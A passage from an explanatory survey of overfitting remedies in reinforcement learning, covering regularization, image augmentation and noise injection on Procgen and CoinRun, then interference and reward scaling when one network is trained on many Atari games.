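Most of the remedies in this section come from work on image classifiers, which also overfit. *Regularization* makes it harder for a network to memorize details of its training data. *Data augmentation* alters the training images so that incidental details are no longer reliable clues. Most of these remedies can be added to ordinary PPO training, so they are easier to adopt than a separate value network or a new way of exploring.

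### Six methods on 500 CoinRun levels

Cobbe and colleagues tried six methods in the original CoinRun. They trained an IMPALA-CNN agent on 500 levels, which normally leads it to solve 99% of the training levels and 80% of new ones.

A *weight penalty*, also called L2 regularization, adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small constant, to the quantity that training minimizes. This penalty pulls each weight slightly toward zero at every update. A network needs large weights to react strongly to a small image detail, so training preserves such a reaction only if it often brings reward. Cobbe and colleagues tried constants up to 0.00025, and 0.0001 worked best.

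*Dropout* sets each of the network's internal outputs to zero with a fixed probability during training, so that the network can't rely on just a few of them. The best probability was 0.1. Dropout narrowed the gap less than the weight penalty did, and it slowed learning so much that these agents trained for 512 million steps instead of 256 million.

*Batch normalization* rescales each layer's outputs using their mean and spread in a batch of images. The same screen then produces slightly different outputs depending on which other screens are in the batch, and this noise makes exact memorization harder. During testing, running averages from training replace the batch's mean and spread, so the noise disappears.

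For data augmentation, Cobbe and colleagues used a variant of *cutout* that covers several rectangular areas of each image with random colours. The rectangles sometimes hide details, such as a particular hill, that an agent could use to recognize a level.

The last two methods make the agent's behaviour more random. In one, the game sometimes replaces the agent's chosen action with a random one. The other raises PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across actions.

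All six methods improved play on new levels. The two kinds of randomness helped most, and about equally. Cobbe and colleagues show these results only as graphs. The comparison is not quite even, because the agents with added randomness trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the weight penalty.

Combining the masks, batch normalization and the weight penalty worked only slightly better than using the best of the three alone. Cobbe and colleagues inferred that these methods may address similar causes, since the gains from addressing separate causes should have added up. They had little success combining added randomness with the other methods and did not know why.

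Cobbe and colleagues did not test why randomness helped so much, but two explanations fit earlier findings. Random actions push the agent off its usual route, so it practises on more of each level, and a larger entropy bonus may keep it from being too confident in unfamiliar levels. They expected the benefit to vary a lot between games and to be smaller where the game is already unpredictable. In the 2018 maze experiments, random starting positions and sticky actions had raised scores on new mazes only a little.

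### Atari games with altered rules

*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested the weight penalty and dropout on a harder kind of generalization, in which the rules or appearance of a game change. The changes came from the modes and difficulty settings included in many Atari games. These variations are small because the designers made them for human players and the console had only 2 kilobytes of memory.

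Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN agents for 50 million frames on the default setting of four games and then tested them on nine other settings with no further training. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the agent scored about 31 points on the default setting but 15.8 on a setting where some of the cars speed up and slow down. On the other two *Freeway* settings, its score first rose and then fell as it trained on the default game, a sign of overfitting.

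The regularized agents used a weight penalty of 0.0001, a dropout probability of 0.05 in the convolutional layers and one of 0.1 in the next layer. The last column gives the score of an ordinary agent trained for 50 million frames on the test setting itself:

| Test setting | Ordinary | Regularized | Trained on this setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*: more and faster traffic | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
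| *Freeway*: the same, with harsher collisions | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| *Freeway*: cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| *Hero*: starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 116.8 | 1,425.2 |
| *Hero*: starts later still | 33.9 | 30.0 | 326.1 |
| *Breakout*: hidden bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 67.6 |
| *Space Invaders*: moving shields | 258.9 | 456.0 | 753.6 |
| *Space Invaders*: moving shields, wider ship | 140.4 | 146.0 | 698.5 |
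| *Space Invaders*: hidden aliens | 179.0 | 290.0 | 518.0 |

Regularization raised the average in seven of the nine settings, but only the *Freeway* gains were large compared with the variation between runs. Farebrother and colleagues had chosen the regularization strength on *Freeway*, which favours that game. In two cases, the regularized agents beat agents trained directly on the test setting, but the directly trained agents had barely learned to play.

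The benefit was larger when the agents could keep training. After another 50 million frames on the *Hero* setting that starts at level 5, agents averaged 4,105 points if they began with the regularized network, 1,425 if they began with random weights, and 497 if they began with the ordinary network. Farebrother and colleagues concluded that regularization helps mainly by producing features that later training can adapt. There were exceptions, such as the *Hero* setting that starts at an even later level, where agents did better starting from random weights than from the regularized network.

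### Altering the images

Laskin, Lee and colleagues tested many image alterations besides coloured masks in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020). Their method, RAD, alters the images before the network trains on them and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The alterations include cropping the image at a random position, rotating it, shifting its colours (*colour jitter*) and passing it through a convolutional layer with random weights, which changes colours and textures.

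Laskin and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100 or 200 easy-mode Procgen levels for 20 million steps. These are average scores on new levels, over three runs, for four of the alterations:

| Game | Training levels | No alteration | Crop | Coloured masks | Colour jitter | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 100 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| BigFish | 200 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
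| StarPilot | 100 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| StarPilot | 200 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 20.6 | 15.7 |
| Jumper | 100 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Jumper | 200 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

When Laskin and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of BigFish, cropping the images raised the score by more than half, while every other augmentation they tried lowered it. No augmentation helped agents trained on 200 levels of Jumper. They suggest that Jumper mainly tests whether an agent can navigate new layouts, and that altering images of old layouts does little to teach this.

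In another test, Laskin and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels that used half of the game's visual themes and tested them on levels with the other half. Random convolution, colour jitter and coloured masks, which all change the image's colours, each helped more than cropping did. This makes sense because the test levels had different artwork.

According to *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, the crop in RAD's published code cut a 64 × 64 window out of a 64 × 64 image, which leaves the image unchanged. It is unclear whether the published scores came from that code, so the crop results call for some caution. But Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, who wrote their own crop, also found a large gain in BigFish, from 4.0 to 9.9.

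Cropping may help because it changes where things appear on the screen. A crop both shifts the picture and hides its edges. Laskin and colleagues tested these effects separately on a simulated walking robot and found that the shift produced the benefit, while hiding the edges made little difference.

### Why this is harder than in image classification

Mirroring a game screen can change which action is correct, whereas a classifier can train on a mirrored photograph of a cat with the same label. If an agent earned a reward by going right to an exit, the mirrored screen shows the exit on the left. Training on that screen with the recorded action teaches the agent to walk away from the exit.

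Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a second problem, which can arise even when the right action stays the same. PPO limits its updates using r, an action's new probability divided by its old one. Before any weights have changed, r should be exactly 1. But RAD computes the new probability from the altered image and the old one from the original image the agent acted on, so r can differ from 1 even then.

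Suppose the agent went left with a probability of 0.5, and the same network gives left a probability of 0.9 on the altered image. Then r is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 before training has changed anything. This is above PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2, so PPO treats the action as already reinforced too strongly and learns nothing from it if it turned out well. If the probability on the altered image is 0.1 instead, r is 0.2, which is below the usual lower limit of 0.8, and PPO learns nothing from the action if it turned out badly.

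Taking both probabilities from the altered image would make r equal to 1 at the start but would not solve the problem, because the agent chose its action from the original image. The correction has to use the action's probability given that image.

When Raileanu and colleagues applied RAD with greyscale images or random convolution in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, the agents could do far worse than agents trained with ordinary PPO.

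### Holding the policy and the value steady

Raileanu and colleagues' remedy, DrAC (data-regularized actor-critic), keeps altered images out of the main PPO calculation. PPO trains on the original images as usual. Two extra terms then penalize the network if its outputs change when the image does:

policy term = KL( policy on original image ‖ policy on altered image )

value term = ( value of original image − value of altered image )²

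total = PPO objective − 0.1 × ( policy term + value term )

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. Suppose an agent chooses left 50% of the time and right 50% of the time on the original image, but 90% and 10% on the altered one. The policy term is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the value function predicts 6 points for the original image and 5 for the altered one, the value term is 1. Together the two terms reduce the objective by about 0.15.

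Training treats the outputs for the original image as fixed targets and adjusts only the outputs for the altered one. Otherwise, the network could reduce the penalty by worsening its outputs for the original image.

DrAC's two terms are useful only if the alteration should not affect the agent's choice. With mirrored screens, they could teach the agent to treat an exit on the left like an exit on the right. DrAC therefore still needs a suitable alteration for each game, and a game's appearance is a poor guide to which one will work best. Ninja and Jumper are both platform games, but colour jitter worked best in Ninja and random convolution in Jumper. Colour jitter also worked best in Miner, which looks quite different from Ninja.

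The version called *UCB-DrAC* chooses the alteration during training from a set of eight. Before each update, it takes the agent's average return after recent updates with each alteration, adds a bonus for alterations it has tried less often, and picks the alteration with the highest total. The UCB agent used the same kind of bonus to explore a grid. UCB-DrAC counts only recent returns because an alteration that makes little difference early on may matter later. In Ninja, it settled on colour jitter only after 15 million of its 25 million training steps. The returns come only from training levels, so the test levels don't influence the choice.

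*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly concludes that alterations should match the task. It reports that choosing alterations with UCB can significantly improve generalization. Methods based on *meta-learning*, in which a second learning process chooses or designs the alterations, have not yet produced sufficiently promising results.

### Blending screens

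Cropping or recolouring a screen produces another view of the same situation. *Mixreg*, the method introduced in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, instead blends screens from two different situations, often from different levels. It mixes the training targets in the same proportion:

blended image = λ × image 1 + (1 − λ) × image 2

blended target = λ × target 1 + (1 − λ) × target 2

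The targets are the action's advantage and the value the network should predict. Suppose λ is 0.7, the first action had an advantage of +2, and the second had an advantage of −1. The network is trained on a picture that is 70% the first screen and 30% the second, with an advantage of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. Actions can't be blended, so mixreg uses the action from the screen with the larger share. It draws λ at random, usually close to 0 or 1, so one screen normally dominates.

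Training on images that blend two levels, which never occur in the game, is meant to make the network's outputs change gradually from one situation to another. A network that has memorized each screen separately can change its outputs abruptly between them. Measurements of the trained networks support this approach, since their internal features changed less for a given change in the image than those of ordinary PPO agents.

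The agents trained on 500 hard-mode levels for 200 million steps. Mixreg clearly beat PPO on average across six games and needed fewer training levels to reach the same score on new levels. Blending the images without blending the targets did not improve results in some of the games.

In the same experiment, three of RAD's alterations (crop, random convolution and coloured masks) scored lower than mixreg, and in some games lower than PPO with no alteration.

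### Noise in the right places

Dropout and similar methods add noise to the network, which can disrupt reinforcement learning in ways that do not arise in image classification. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues identify three such problems in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019). Noise during play can make the agent take a fatal action, which ends the episode before the agent sees what comes next. Noise also makes the probability ratio r less reliable, because the old and new probabilities may come from networks with different random parts switched off. Finally, noise in the value function makes the estimated advantages less accurate.

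*Selective noise injection* switches off regularization noise when the agent plays and when the value function makes predictions. The policy update combines a calculation without noise, which keeps training stable, with one that includes noise, which discourages memorization.

This is consistent with the results of Cobbe and colleagues, who got their largest gains from random actions. In CoinRun the game carried out those actions, so the network's own calculations stayed free of noise. Both groups also agree that randomness during play has a drawback, since Cobbe and colleagues had to train for twice as long.

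Igl and colleagues combined selective noise with an *information bottleneck*. The network passes the policy numbers drawn at random from a range that it sets, rather than exact features of the image. A penalty pushes these ranges toward one standard shape shared by all images. Passing on more detail about an image increases the penalty, so training favors keeping only the details that help the agent choose actions. They expected this to matter most early in training, when the agent has seen only the first part of each level and coincidences are common. They report that the combined method, *IBAC-SNI*, clearly outperformed earlier methods on CoinRun.

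### A comparison under one protocol

These papers used different protocols, so the best direct comparison comes from Raileanu and colleagues. They trained every method on 200 easy-mode levels of all sixteen Procgen games for 25 million steps, ten times each. The table expresses each method's score as a percentage of PPO's score in the same game, averaged over the games:

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
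|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixreg | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| RAD, best alteration for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| DrAC, random choice at each update | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| DrAC, crop in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| DrAC, best alteration for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |

Choosing the alteration at random brought almost no benefit, while cropping in every game achieved most of the gain. The two rows with the best alteration for each game have an advantage, because Raileanu and colleagues chose it using scores on new levels. UCB-DrAC did as well without using those scores.

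The extra loss terms also help. A version of UCB-DrAC without them, which fed the altered images straight into PPO, scored 125.9 on new levels. In tests with the best alteration for each game, the score was 138.1 with both terms, 126.6 with only the policy term and 115.4 with only the value term.

Mixreg did worse than cropping here, although it beat cropping in the paper that introduced it. Part of the reason may be that the two groups cropped differently. The mixreg experiments enlarged the image to 75 × 75 pixels and cut a 64 × 64 window from it, which always loses part of the screen. Raileanu and colleagues first added a 12-pixel border on every side, so their windows can shift the picture further and sometimes keep nearly all of it. The difficulty mode and the length of training also differed. Each group's method came first in its own comparison, and neither result shows which method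 is better in general.

The IBAC-SNI row is less reliable than the others. Much of its average comes from Heist, where the paper lists a score of 9.8 on new levels but only 4.8 on training levels, which is implausible. Without Heist, the average on new levels falls to about 83. Raileanu and colleagues also used settings that Igl and colleagues had chosen for CoinRun, so the method might have scored higher in the other fifteen games with settings tuned for them.

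Reporting scores as percentages of PPO's score can make small gains look large. In BigFish, UCB-DrAC scored 9.7 on new levels, or 243% of PPO's 4.0, but a near-optimal player scores 40. The median across games is less sensitive to such cases. UCB-DrAC's median on new levels was 118.5%, well below its mean of 139.7%.

Raileanu and colleagues tested how much their agents depended on the background by replacing it in training screens with one from another Procgen game. The right action stayed the same, so an ideal policy would not change. On a measure that is zero when two policies are identical, PPO's policy changed by 0.25 on average, RAD's by 0.19 and UCB-DrAC's by 0.16. Backgrounds therefore still influenced UCB-DrAC, but about a third less than they influenced PPO.

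### A simpler network and a simpler policy

Augmentation trains a network to ignore a change by showing it many examples. Another option is to design the network so that the change affects it less. Impoola, the pooling change that Trumpp and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the network less sensitive to position, while cropping trains a similar tolerance by shifting the image. Impoola's 17% gain on unseen levels is not directly comparable with UCB-DrAC's gain of about 40%, because Impoola's was measured against a stronger baseline network.

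A newer method penalizes complicated policies directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, start from blended screens, as mixreg does, but do not give the network a target for them. They take two screens from a training batch, blend them in four different proportions and record the policy's probabilities for each blend. Then they fit a curve to the results. The penalty is larger the more the curve bends:

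effective degree = |c₁| × 1 + |c₂| × 2 + |c₃| × 3

The c's are the sizes of the straight, once-bent and twice-bent parts of the curve. If the probability of jumping rises steadily from 0.2 on one screen to 0.8 on the other, the curve has only a straight part, of size 0.3, and the effective degree is 0.3. If the probability is 0.2 on both screens but rises to 0.8 halfway between them, the curve has only a once-bent part, also of size 0.3, and the effective degree is 0.6. The probability covers the same range in both cases, but the penalty is twice as large in the second.

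Zhang and colleagues apply the penalty only to the policy network. The value function sometimes needs to change abruptly, for example at the edge of a cliff, where a small step greatly changes the future reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on 500 hard-mode levels of the Procgen games Dodgeball, FruitBot, Jumper and StarPilot, with three runs of each. Training lasted 50 million steps, or 100 million in FruitBot. Compared with PPO, the penalty raised the final score on new levels in three games and made learning faster in Jumper. They plotted results only for new levels, so it is unclear whether the penalty narrowed the generalization gap or helped the agents learn the games better overall. They also did not compare it with augmentation or other regularizers in these games.

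A preference for simple solutions can fail when the simplest solution is wrong. Zhang and colleagues showed this with images that combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. Networks trained with and without the penalty both relied almost entirely on the digit, and their accuracy fell from over 99% to about 48% when the digits were random. CoinRun agents face a similar choice, since running to the end of the level may be a simpler rule than looking for the coin.

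### How much of the gap remains

UCB-DrAC has the highest average on new levels in the comparison above. Raileanu and colleagues list its scores for each game, so it is possible to convert them to normalized returns. One PPO score needs correcting first. The paper lists 11.7 for new Dodgeball levels, but only 1.7 fits its published averages. The means over the sixteen games are then:

| Method | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
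|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| UCB-DrAC | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

UCB-DrAC leaves more than three quarters of PPO's gap between training levels and new ones. It raised the score on new levels by 0.10, but about half of that gain was matched by better play on the training levels. Even with no gap, its agents would score only 0.59 on new levels, so a large part of their shortfall is not due to the levels being unfamiliar.

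The largest remaining gaps are in Maze, at 0.48, and Heist, at 0.45. Both games require the agent to find a route through a new layout. In Heist, UCB-DrAC scored 4.0 on new levels, only slightly above the 3.5 that an agent can reach without seeing the screen. In Procgen's version of CoinRun, UCB-DrAC scored 8.5 on new levels, the same as PPO.

Adding a method that chooses which levels to replay raised UCB-DrAC's average to 176% of PPO's score on new levels, so agents trained on 200 levels can generalize better than they do with augmentation alone.

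Adding training levels can help much more than these methods. In the original CoinRun, going from 500 to 4,000 levels removed about nine tenths of the IMPALA-CNN's generalization gap. Laskin and colleagues tested both remedies in the same games. Agents trained on 100 levels with the best augmentation did at least as well as agents trained on 200 levels with none, scoring 5.4 versus 4.3 in BigFish, 22.4 versus 20.3 in StarPilot and 6.1 versus 6.0 in Jumper.

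In these three games, a well-chosen alteration helped at least as much as doubling the number of training levels. That is useful when a game has a fixed set of levels, as Sonic does. But in some Procgen games, PPO agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels, between five and six doublings from 200, before they played new levels as well as their training levels.

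## Training one network on many Atari games

Each agent described so far learned a single game. Training one network on many games raises the question of whether learning one game interferes with learning another. A separate question is whether this training helps the network with a game it has never played.

*Negative transfer* means that learning one task worsens performance on another. For example, suppose one network trains on Pong and Breakout together, and another trains only on Breakout, with the same amount of Breakout practice. Transfer is negative if the joint network scores lower in Breakout and positive if it scores higher. This comparison doesn't measure generalization to new levels, because both networks are tested on a game they trained on.

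Atari scores differ enormously between games, so researchers usually convert them to a *human-normalized score*:

human-normalized score = (agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score)

If random play scores 100 points, a human scores 1,100 and an agent scores 600, the agent's human-normalized score is 50%. The scale has no upper limit, and in some games agents reach thousands of percent.

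### One network on 57 games

Espeholt and colleagues made the best-known comparison in the paper that introduced IMPALA. In IMPALA, many copies of the current policy play in parallel and send their experience to a central program, which updates one set of weights. To train on many games, Espeholt and colleagues assigned a fixed number of copies to each game. The network received the last four screens as input, but no label identifying the game. It trained on 200 million frames of each of 57 Atari games, or 11.4 billion frames in total. For comparison, 57 separate networks of the same design each trained on 200 million frames of one game.

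The joint network's mean human-normalized score was 176.9%, while the separate networks averaged 957.6%. The joint network's median was only 59.7%, so in at least half of the games it played worse than the human.

The two means make the loss look more uniform than it was. A few games with huge scores can dominate a mean: five games at 20%, 40%, 60%, 100% and 5,000% have a mean of 1,044% but a median of 60%. The raw scores for individual games show how uneven the effect was:

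| Game | One network for all 57 games | Separate network |
|---|---|---|
| *Space Invaders* | 200 | 43,596 |
| *Q\*bert* | 10,717 | 351,200 |
| *Breakout* | 36 | 787 |
| *Pong* | 8.6 | 21.0 |
| *Krull* | 10,808 | 8,147 |
| *Kangaroo* | 8,241 | 1,632 |
| *Frostbite* | 2,744 | 318 |
| *Enduro* | 971 | 0 |
| *Freeway* | 21 | 0 |

The separate networks did better in most games, often by a wide margin. But they scored nothing in *Enduro* and *Freeway*, while the joint network learned to play both. Behavior it learned in other games may have led it to its first rewards in these two.

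Another possible reason is that only the joint network had *population-based training*. This method trains several copies of an agent at once, here 24, and repeatedly adjusts settings such as the learning rate toward those of the best-performing copies. The separate networks used one fixed group of settings. This difference favoured the joint network, so it may explain some of its wins but not its losses. The method also required much more training than the 11.4 billion frames, which count only one of the 24 copies.

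The same method gave a different result on DMLab-30, where the joint network did slightly better than the separate networks. DMLab-30 is a set of 30 tasks in a three-dimensional world called DeepMind Lab, including finding a way through mazes, following written instructions and playing laser tag. Espeholt and colleagues capped each task's score at 100% before averaging, so a few high scores could not dominate the average. Without population-based training, the joint network averaged 46.5% and the separate networks 44.5%. With it, the joint network reached 49.4%.

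The joint network's lead on DeepMind Lab was only two points, but on Atari it had lost heavily. The DeepMind Lab tasks share the same controls, first-person view and physics, so what a network learns about moving around in one task is useful in the others. Espeholt and colleagues saw positive transfer particularly in the language and laser-tag tasks. Atari games share little beyond the controller, so the skills they require may be incompatible, but there was also a simpler problem.

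### Unequal reward scales

Some Atari games give rewards hundreds of times larger than others. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* that this caused much of the difficulty in training one network on many games. In IMPALA, the size of a policy update is proportional to the advantage, the difference between the return and the value function's prediction. A game with large returns therefore produces large updates, whether or not the agent has more to learn there.

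In *Crazy Climber*, the average return that Hessel and colleagues tracked during training rose above 2,500, while in *Bowling* it never exceeded 15. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the value function predicts the average in both games, and the agent then does unusually well in each:

| Game | Average return | Typical variation | New return | Advantage | Rescaled advantage |
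|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Crazy Climber* | 2,500 | 500 | 3,000 | 500 | 1 |
| *Bowling* | 12 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 1 |

The two results are equally good by the standards of their games. Without rescaling, *Crazy Climber* affects the shared weights about 167 times as strongly, so the network mostly learns *Crazy Climber*.

Atari researchers had long used a crude remedy called *reward clipping*, which limits every reward to between −1 and 1, and IMPALA's 57-game experiment used it too. Clipping changes the goal, because an agent then tries to collect many rewards instead of large ones. Returns also still differ between games that reward the player often and games that do so rarely. With a discount of 1% per step, a game that gives 1 point at every step has a return of about 100, while a game that gives 1 point every 100 steps has an average return of about 1.

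Researchers cannot simply divide each game's rewards by a constant chosen in advance, because returns grow as the agent improves. In some games, they grew by several orders of magnitude during training.

PopArt rescales the returns continually. It gives the value function a separate output for each game and keeps two running averages per game, one of the return G and one of its square:

new μ = (1 − β) × old μ + β × G

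new ν = (1 − β) × old ν + β × G²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

Here μ is the game's average return and σ its standard deviation, which measures how much returns vary. β is 0.0003, so the averages mostly reflect the last few thousand updates. The value function predicts a normalized return n, and the policy update uses

rescaled advantage = (G − μ) / σ − n

In the example, n is 0 in both games because the value function predicts the average. The rescaled advantage is then (3,000 − 2,500) / 500 = 1 in *Crazy Climber* and (15 − 12) / 3 = 1 in *Bowling*.

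Rescaling creates a problem of its own. The prediction in ordinary points is σ × n + μ, so whenever μ or σ changes, every prediction for that game changes too, even if it was already right. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer of the value function at the same moment. If w is that layer's weights for the game and b the constant it adds, then

new w = (old σ / new σ) × w

new b = (old σ × b + old μ − new μ) / new σ

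Suppose μ is 100, σ is 20 and n is 0.5, which gives a prediction of 20 × 0.5 + 100 = 110 points. If μ rises to 120 and σ to 40, the same n would give a prediction of 140 points. The adjustment changes n to (20 × 0.5 + 100 − 120) / 40 = −0.25, which keeps the prediction at 40 × (−0.25) + 120 = 110 points.

The value function needs the game's identity as an input, but only during training. The policy never receives it and has to identify the game from the screen.

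Hessel and colleagues trained IMPALA on the 57 games with and without PopArt, using population-based training for both. These are the median human-normalized scores:

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

With the original rewards, ordinary IMPALA learned almost nothing in at least half of the games. Adding PopArt made its performance nearly the same with clipped and original rewards.

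The separate value outputs also made the network slightly larger, so Hessel and colleagues tested a version with those outputs but no rescaling. That version did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA, so the gain came from the rescaling.

PopArt changes only how strongly each game affects the weights, yet it nearly doubled the median score when rewards were clipped. It does not make the games more alike or separate the skills they require, so much of the joint network's weakness on Atari came from unequal scales rather than incompatible skills.

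It is harder to tell how much negative transfer remained, because Hessel and colleagues did not use PopArt to train a separate network for each game. The IMPALA paper lists a median score of 187% for separate agents trained with another algorithm, Reactor, well above PopArt's 110.7%. Because the algorithms differ, this is only a rough sign that joint training still lowered scores.

PopArt also helped in DeepMind Lab, where the tasks have more in common. With a larger set of actions than in the original experiment, IMPALA scored 58.4% on the test tasks without PopArt and 72.8% with it. On Atari, PopArt made the agent less dependent on familiar starting positions. When episodes began partway through games played by humans, IMPALA's median score fell from 59.7% to 28.5% without PopArt, but only from 110.7% to 101.5% with it.

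### Updates that oppose each other

Two games with equal reward scales can still require opposite changes to the same weights. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition of this *gradient conflict*. A game's gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight to improve at that game. Two games conflict if the cosine of the angle between their gradients is negative, which means that a small step along one game's gradient worsens performance on the other.

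Suppose a network has only two weights. Game A would improve fastest if the weights changed by (1, 0), and game B if they changed by (−0.6, 0.8). The games conflict over the first weight, and the cosine between the two changes is −0.6. Training on both games adds the changes, which moves the weights by (0.4, 0.8). To a first approximation, each game then improves by 0.4, compared with 1 from its own update, so the network still learns both games but more slowly.

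Multiplying game A's rewards by 100 makes the combined change (99.4, 0.8). Game B now gets worse by 59, whereas with the original rewards the conflict only slowed progress on both games. PopArt would bring the two updates back to a similar size but would not change their directions, so the conflict would remain.

Several methods try to remove the conflict by altering the gradients before adding them up, but the results on Atari have been disappointing. In *UniZero* (2024), Pu and colleagues report that two such methods, PCGrad and CAGrad, made little difference. In 2025, Pu and colleagues tried another, which helped in some games but not in others and made each training step take about 40% longer.

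### Interference within a single game

A network that plays only one game can have the same problem, because different parts of the game may require different behavior. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the player moves through rooms with different obstacles. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) trained a Rainbow agent on this game, with a bonus for exploring, in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. Its score stopped improving at about 6,600 points, however long it trained.

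They then started a second agent with the same design, which began every episode where the first agent had got stuck. Its updates changed only its own weights, so learning the later rooms could not damage the first agent's ability to reach them. The second agent got well past that point, and the best total score was 14,500. It made progress whether it started with a copy of the first agent's weights or with random ones.

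The first agent got stuck because it could not learn from later parts of the game without getting worse at earlier parts. A lack of exploration does not explain this, since the agent's stored experience already included screens from beyond the point where it got stuck.

Fedus and colleagues repeated the experiment across the Atari games, without the exploration bonus. They started the second agent from the point where the first had reached its highest score in a recorded episode. The second agent improved on the first in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. Training a single agent for twice as long gave a median gain of 3.3%, and doubling both its training time and the size of its network gave 7.4%. With the simpler DQN algorithm, adding a second agent gave a gain of 17%.

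Some of the second agent's gain may come from extra practice on the later part of the game. It spends all its time there, while the first agent reaches that part only occasionally. Training the first agent for longer does not fully correct for this difference.

A separate measurement by Fedus and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They divided games into segments by the current score, trained the network briefly on one segment, and checked how its prediction errors changed in the others. In *Pong*, training on any segment usually reduced the errors everywhere. *Q\*bert* was similar, apart from the opening segment. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. *Breakout* also showed strong interference, although it looks like one simple task from start to finish. Training on its later segments harmed predictions for earlier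 ones more than the reverse.

Interference occurs even in a network trained on one game. When a network trained on many games does worse than one trained on a single game, the gap measures only the harm that the other games add.

### Two reports on the same joint model

The most recent of these experiments use agents that plan. *UniZero* trains a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, to predict how a game will continue. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. It uses the same transformer for every game, with separate output layers for each.

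The *UniZero* paper reports positive transfer from training one model on eight Atari games. Within 400,000 steps, the joint model reached a mean human-normalized score of 46% and a median of 41%, compared with 32% and 17% for separate models. It scored higher in six of the eight games. The largest improvement was in *Alien*, from 580 points to 1,003, which the paper attributes to the game's similarity to *Ms. Pac-Man*, another maze game in the set. On 26 games, the paper describes the joint and separate models' scores as comparable.

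However, the joint model was larger than the single-game models, with 12 transformer layers compared with the standard 2 for a single game. The paper found that larger joint models learned faster in all eight games, so some of the joint model's lead may come from its size rather than from training on several games together.

A year later, Pu and colleagues again trained one UniZero model on eight Atari games, with much worse results. It learned *Pong* and *Hero* steadily, but its scores in *Seaquest* and *ChopperCommand* rose at first and then collapsed. At the same time, a growing share of the transformer's neurons became inactive, and the numbers it used to represent the game became very large. Pu and colleagues call this a collapse of *plasticity*, the network's ability to keep learning from new data.

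The two reports may describe different versions of the model. The 2024 model used a technique called SimNorm to keep its internal numbers within a fixed range. In 2025, Pu and colleagues tried adding SimNorm and found that it prevented the collapse, which suggests that the version that collapsed did not have it. They also found that SimNorm limited the final scores on these varied games.

Their own solution, *ScaleZero*, uses a *mixture of experts*. It replaces part of each transformer layer with several smaller networks, and a learned router sends each input to only a few of them. Different games can then use and change different weights. Pu and colleagues derive a limit on the gradient conflict in such a layer:

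conflict ≤ G × cos(u, v)

G is the largest conflict in any single expert, while u and v list how strongly the two games affect each expert. If both games use the same experts to the same degree, the cosine is 1 and the limit is no lower than before. If they share no experts, the cosine is 0 and they cannot conflict in that layer. This only helps if the router learns to send conflicting games to different experts, and doing so also prevents training on one game from improving that layer for the other.

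The mixture of experts improved scores more than any other change they tested. Telling the network which game it was playing sped up early learning in simple games but did little in the long run. These are the human-normalized scores on 26 games:

| Model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| UniZero, separate models | 38% | 21% |
| UniZero, one joint model | 31% | 16% |
| ScaleZero, one joint model | 39% | 16% |

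The joint UniZero model scored lower than the separate models on both measures, so transfer here was negative overall. ScaleZero matched the separate models' mean but not their median, which means a few high-scoring games made up for weaker results on others.

The table does not show that ScaleZero avoids negative transfer. Its new design might also improve scores on single games, so Pu and colleagues would need to compare it with ScaleZero models trained separately on each game. All these scores also come from short training. The 26 games belong to a benchmark built around 100,000 steps per game, about two hours of play, whereas the IMPALA networks trained on 200 million frames of each game. A network with so little training on each game has more to gain from training on the others.

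### Learning a new game after other games

Even if games interfere with each other, a network trained on several of them might learn another one faster than a network starting from random weights. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) tested this in *Actor-Mimic: Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a separate expert DQN agent on each game, then trained a single student network to choose actions as the experts did.

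Parisotto and colleagues also had to deal with unequal scales. DQN's action values differ so much between games that a student could not easily learn to copy them directly. They therefore turned each expert's values into probabilities:

probability of an action = e^(value / τ) / sum of e^(value / τ) over all actions
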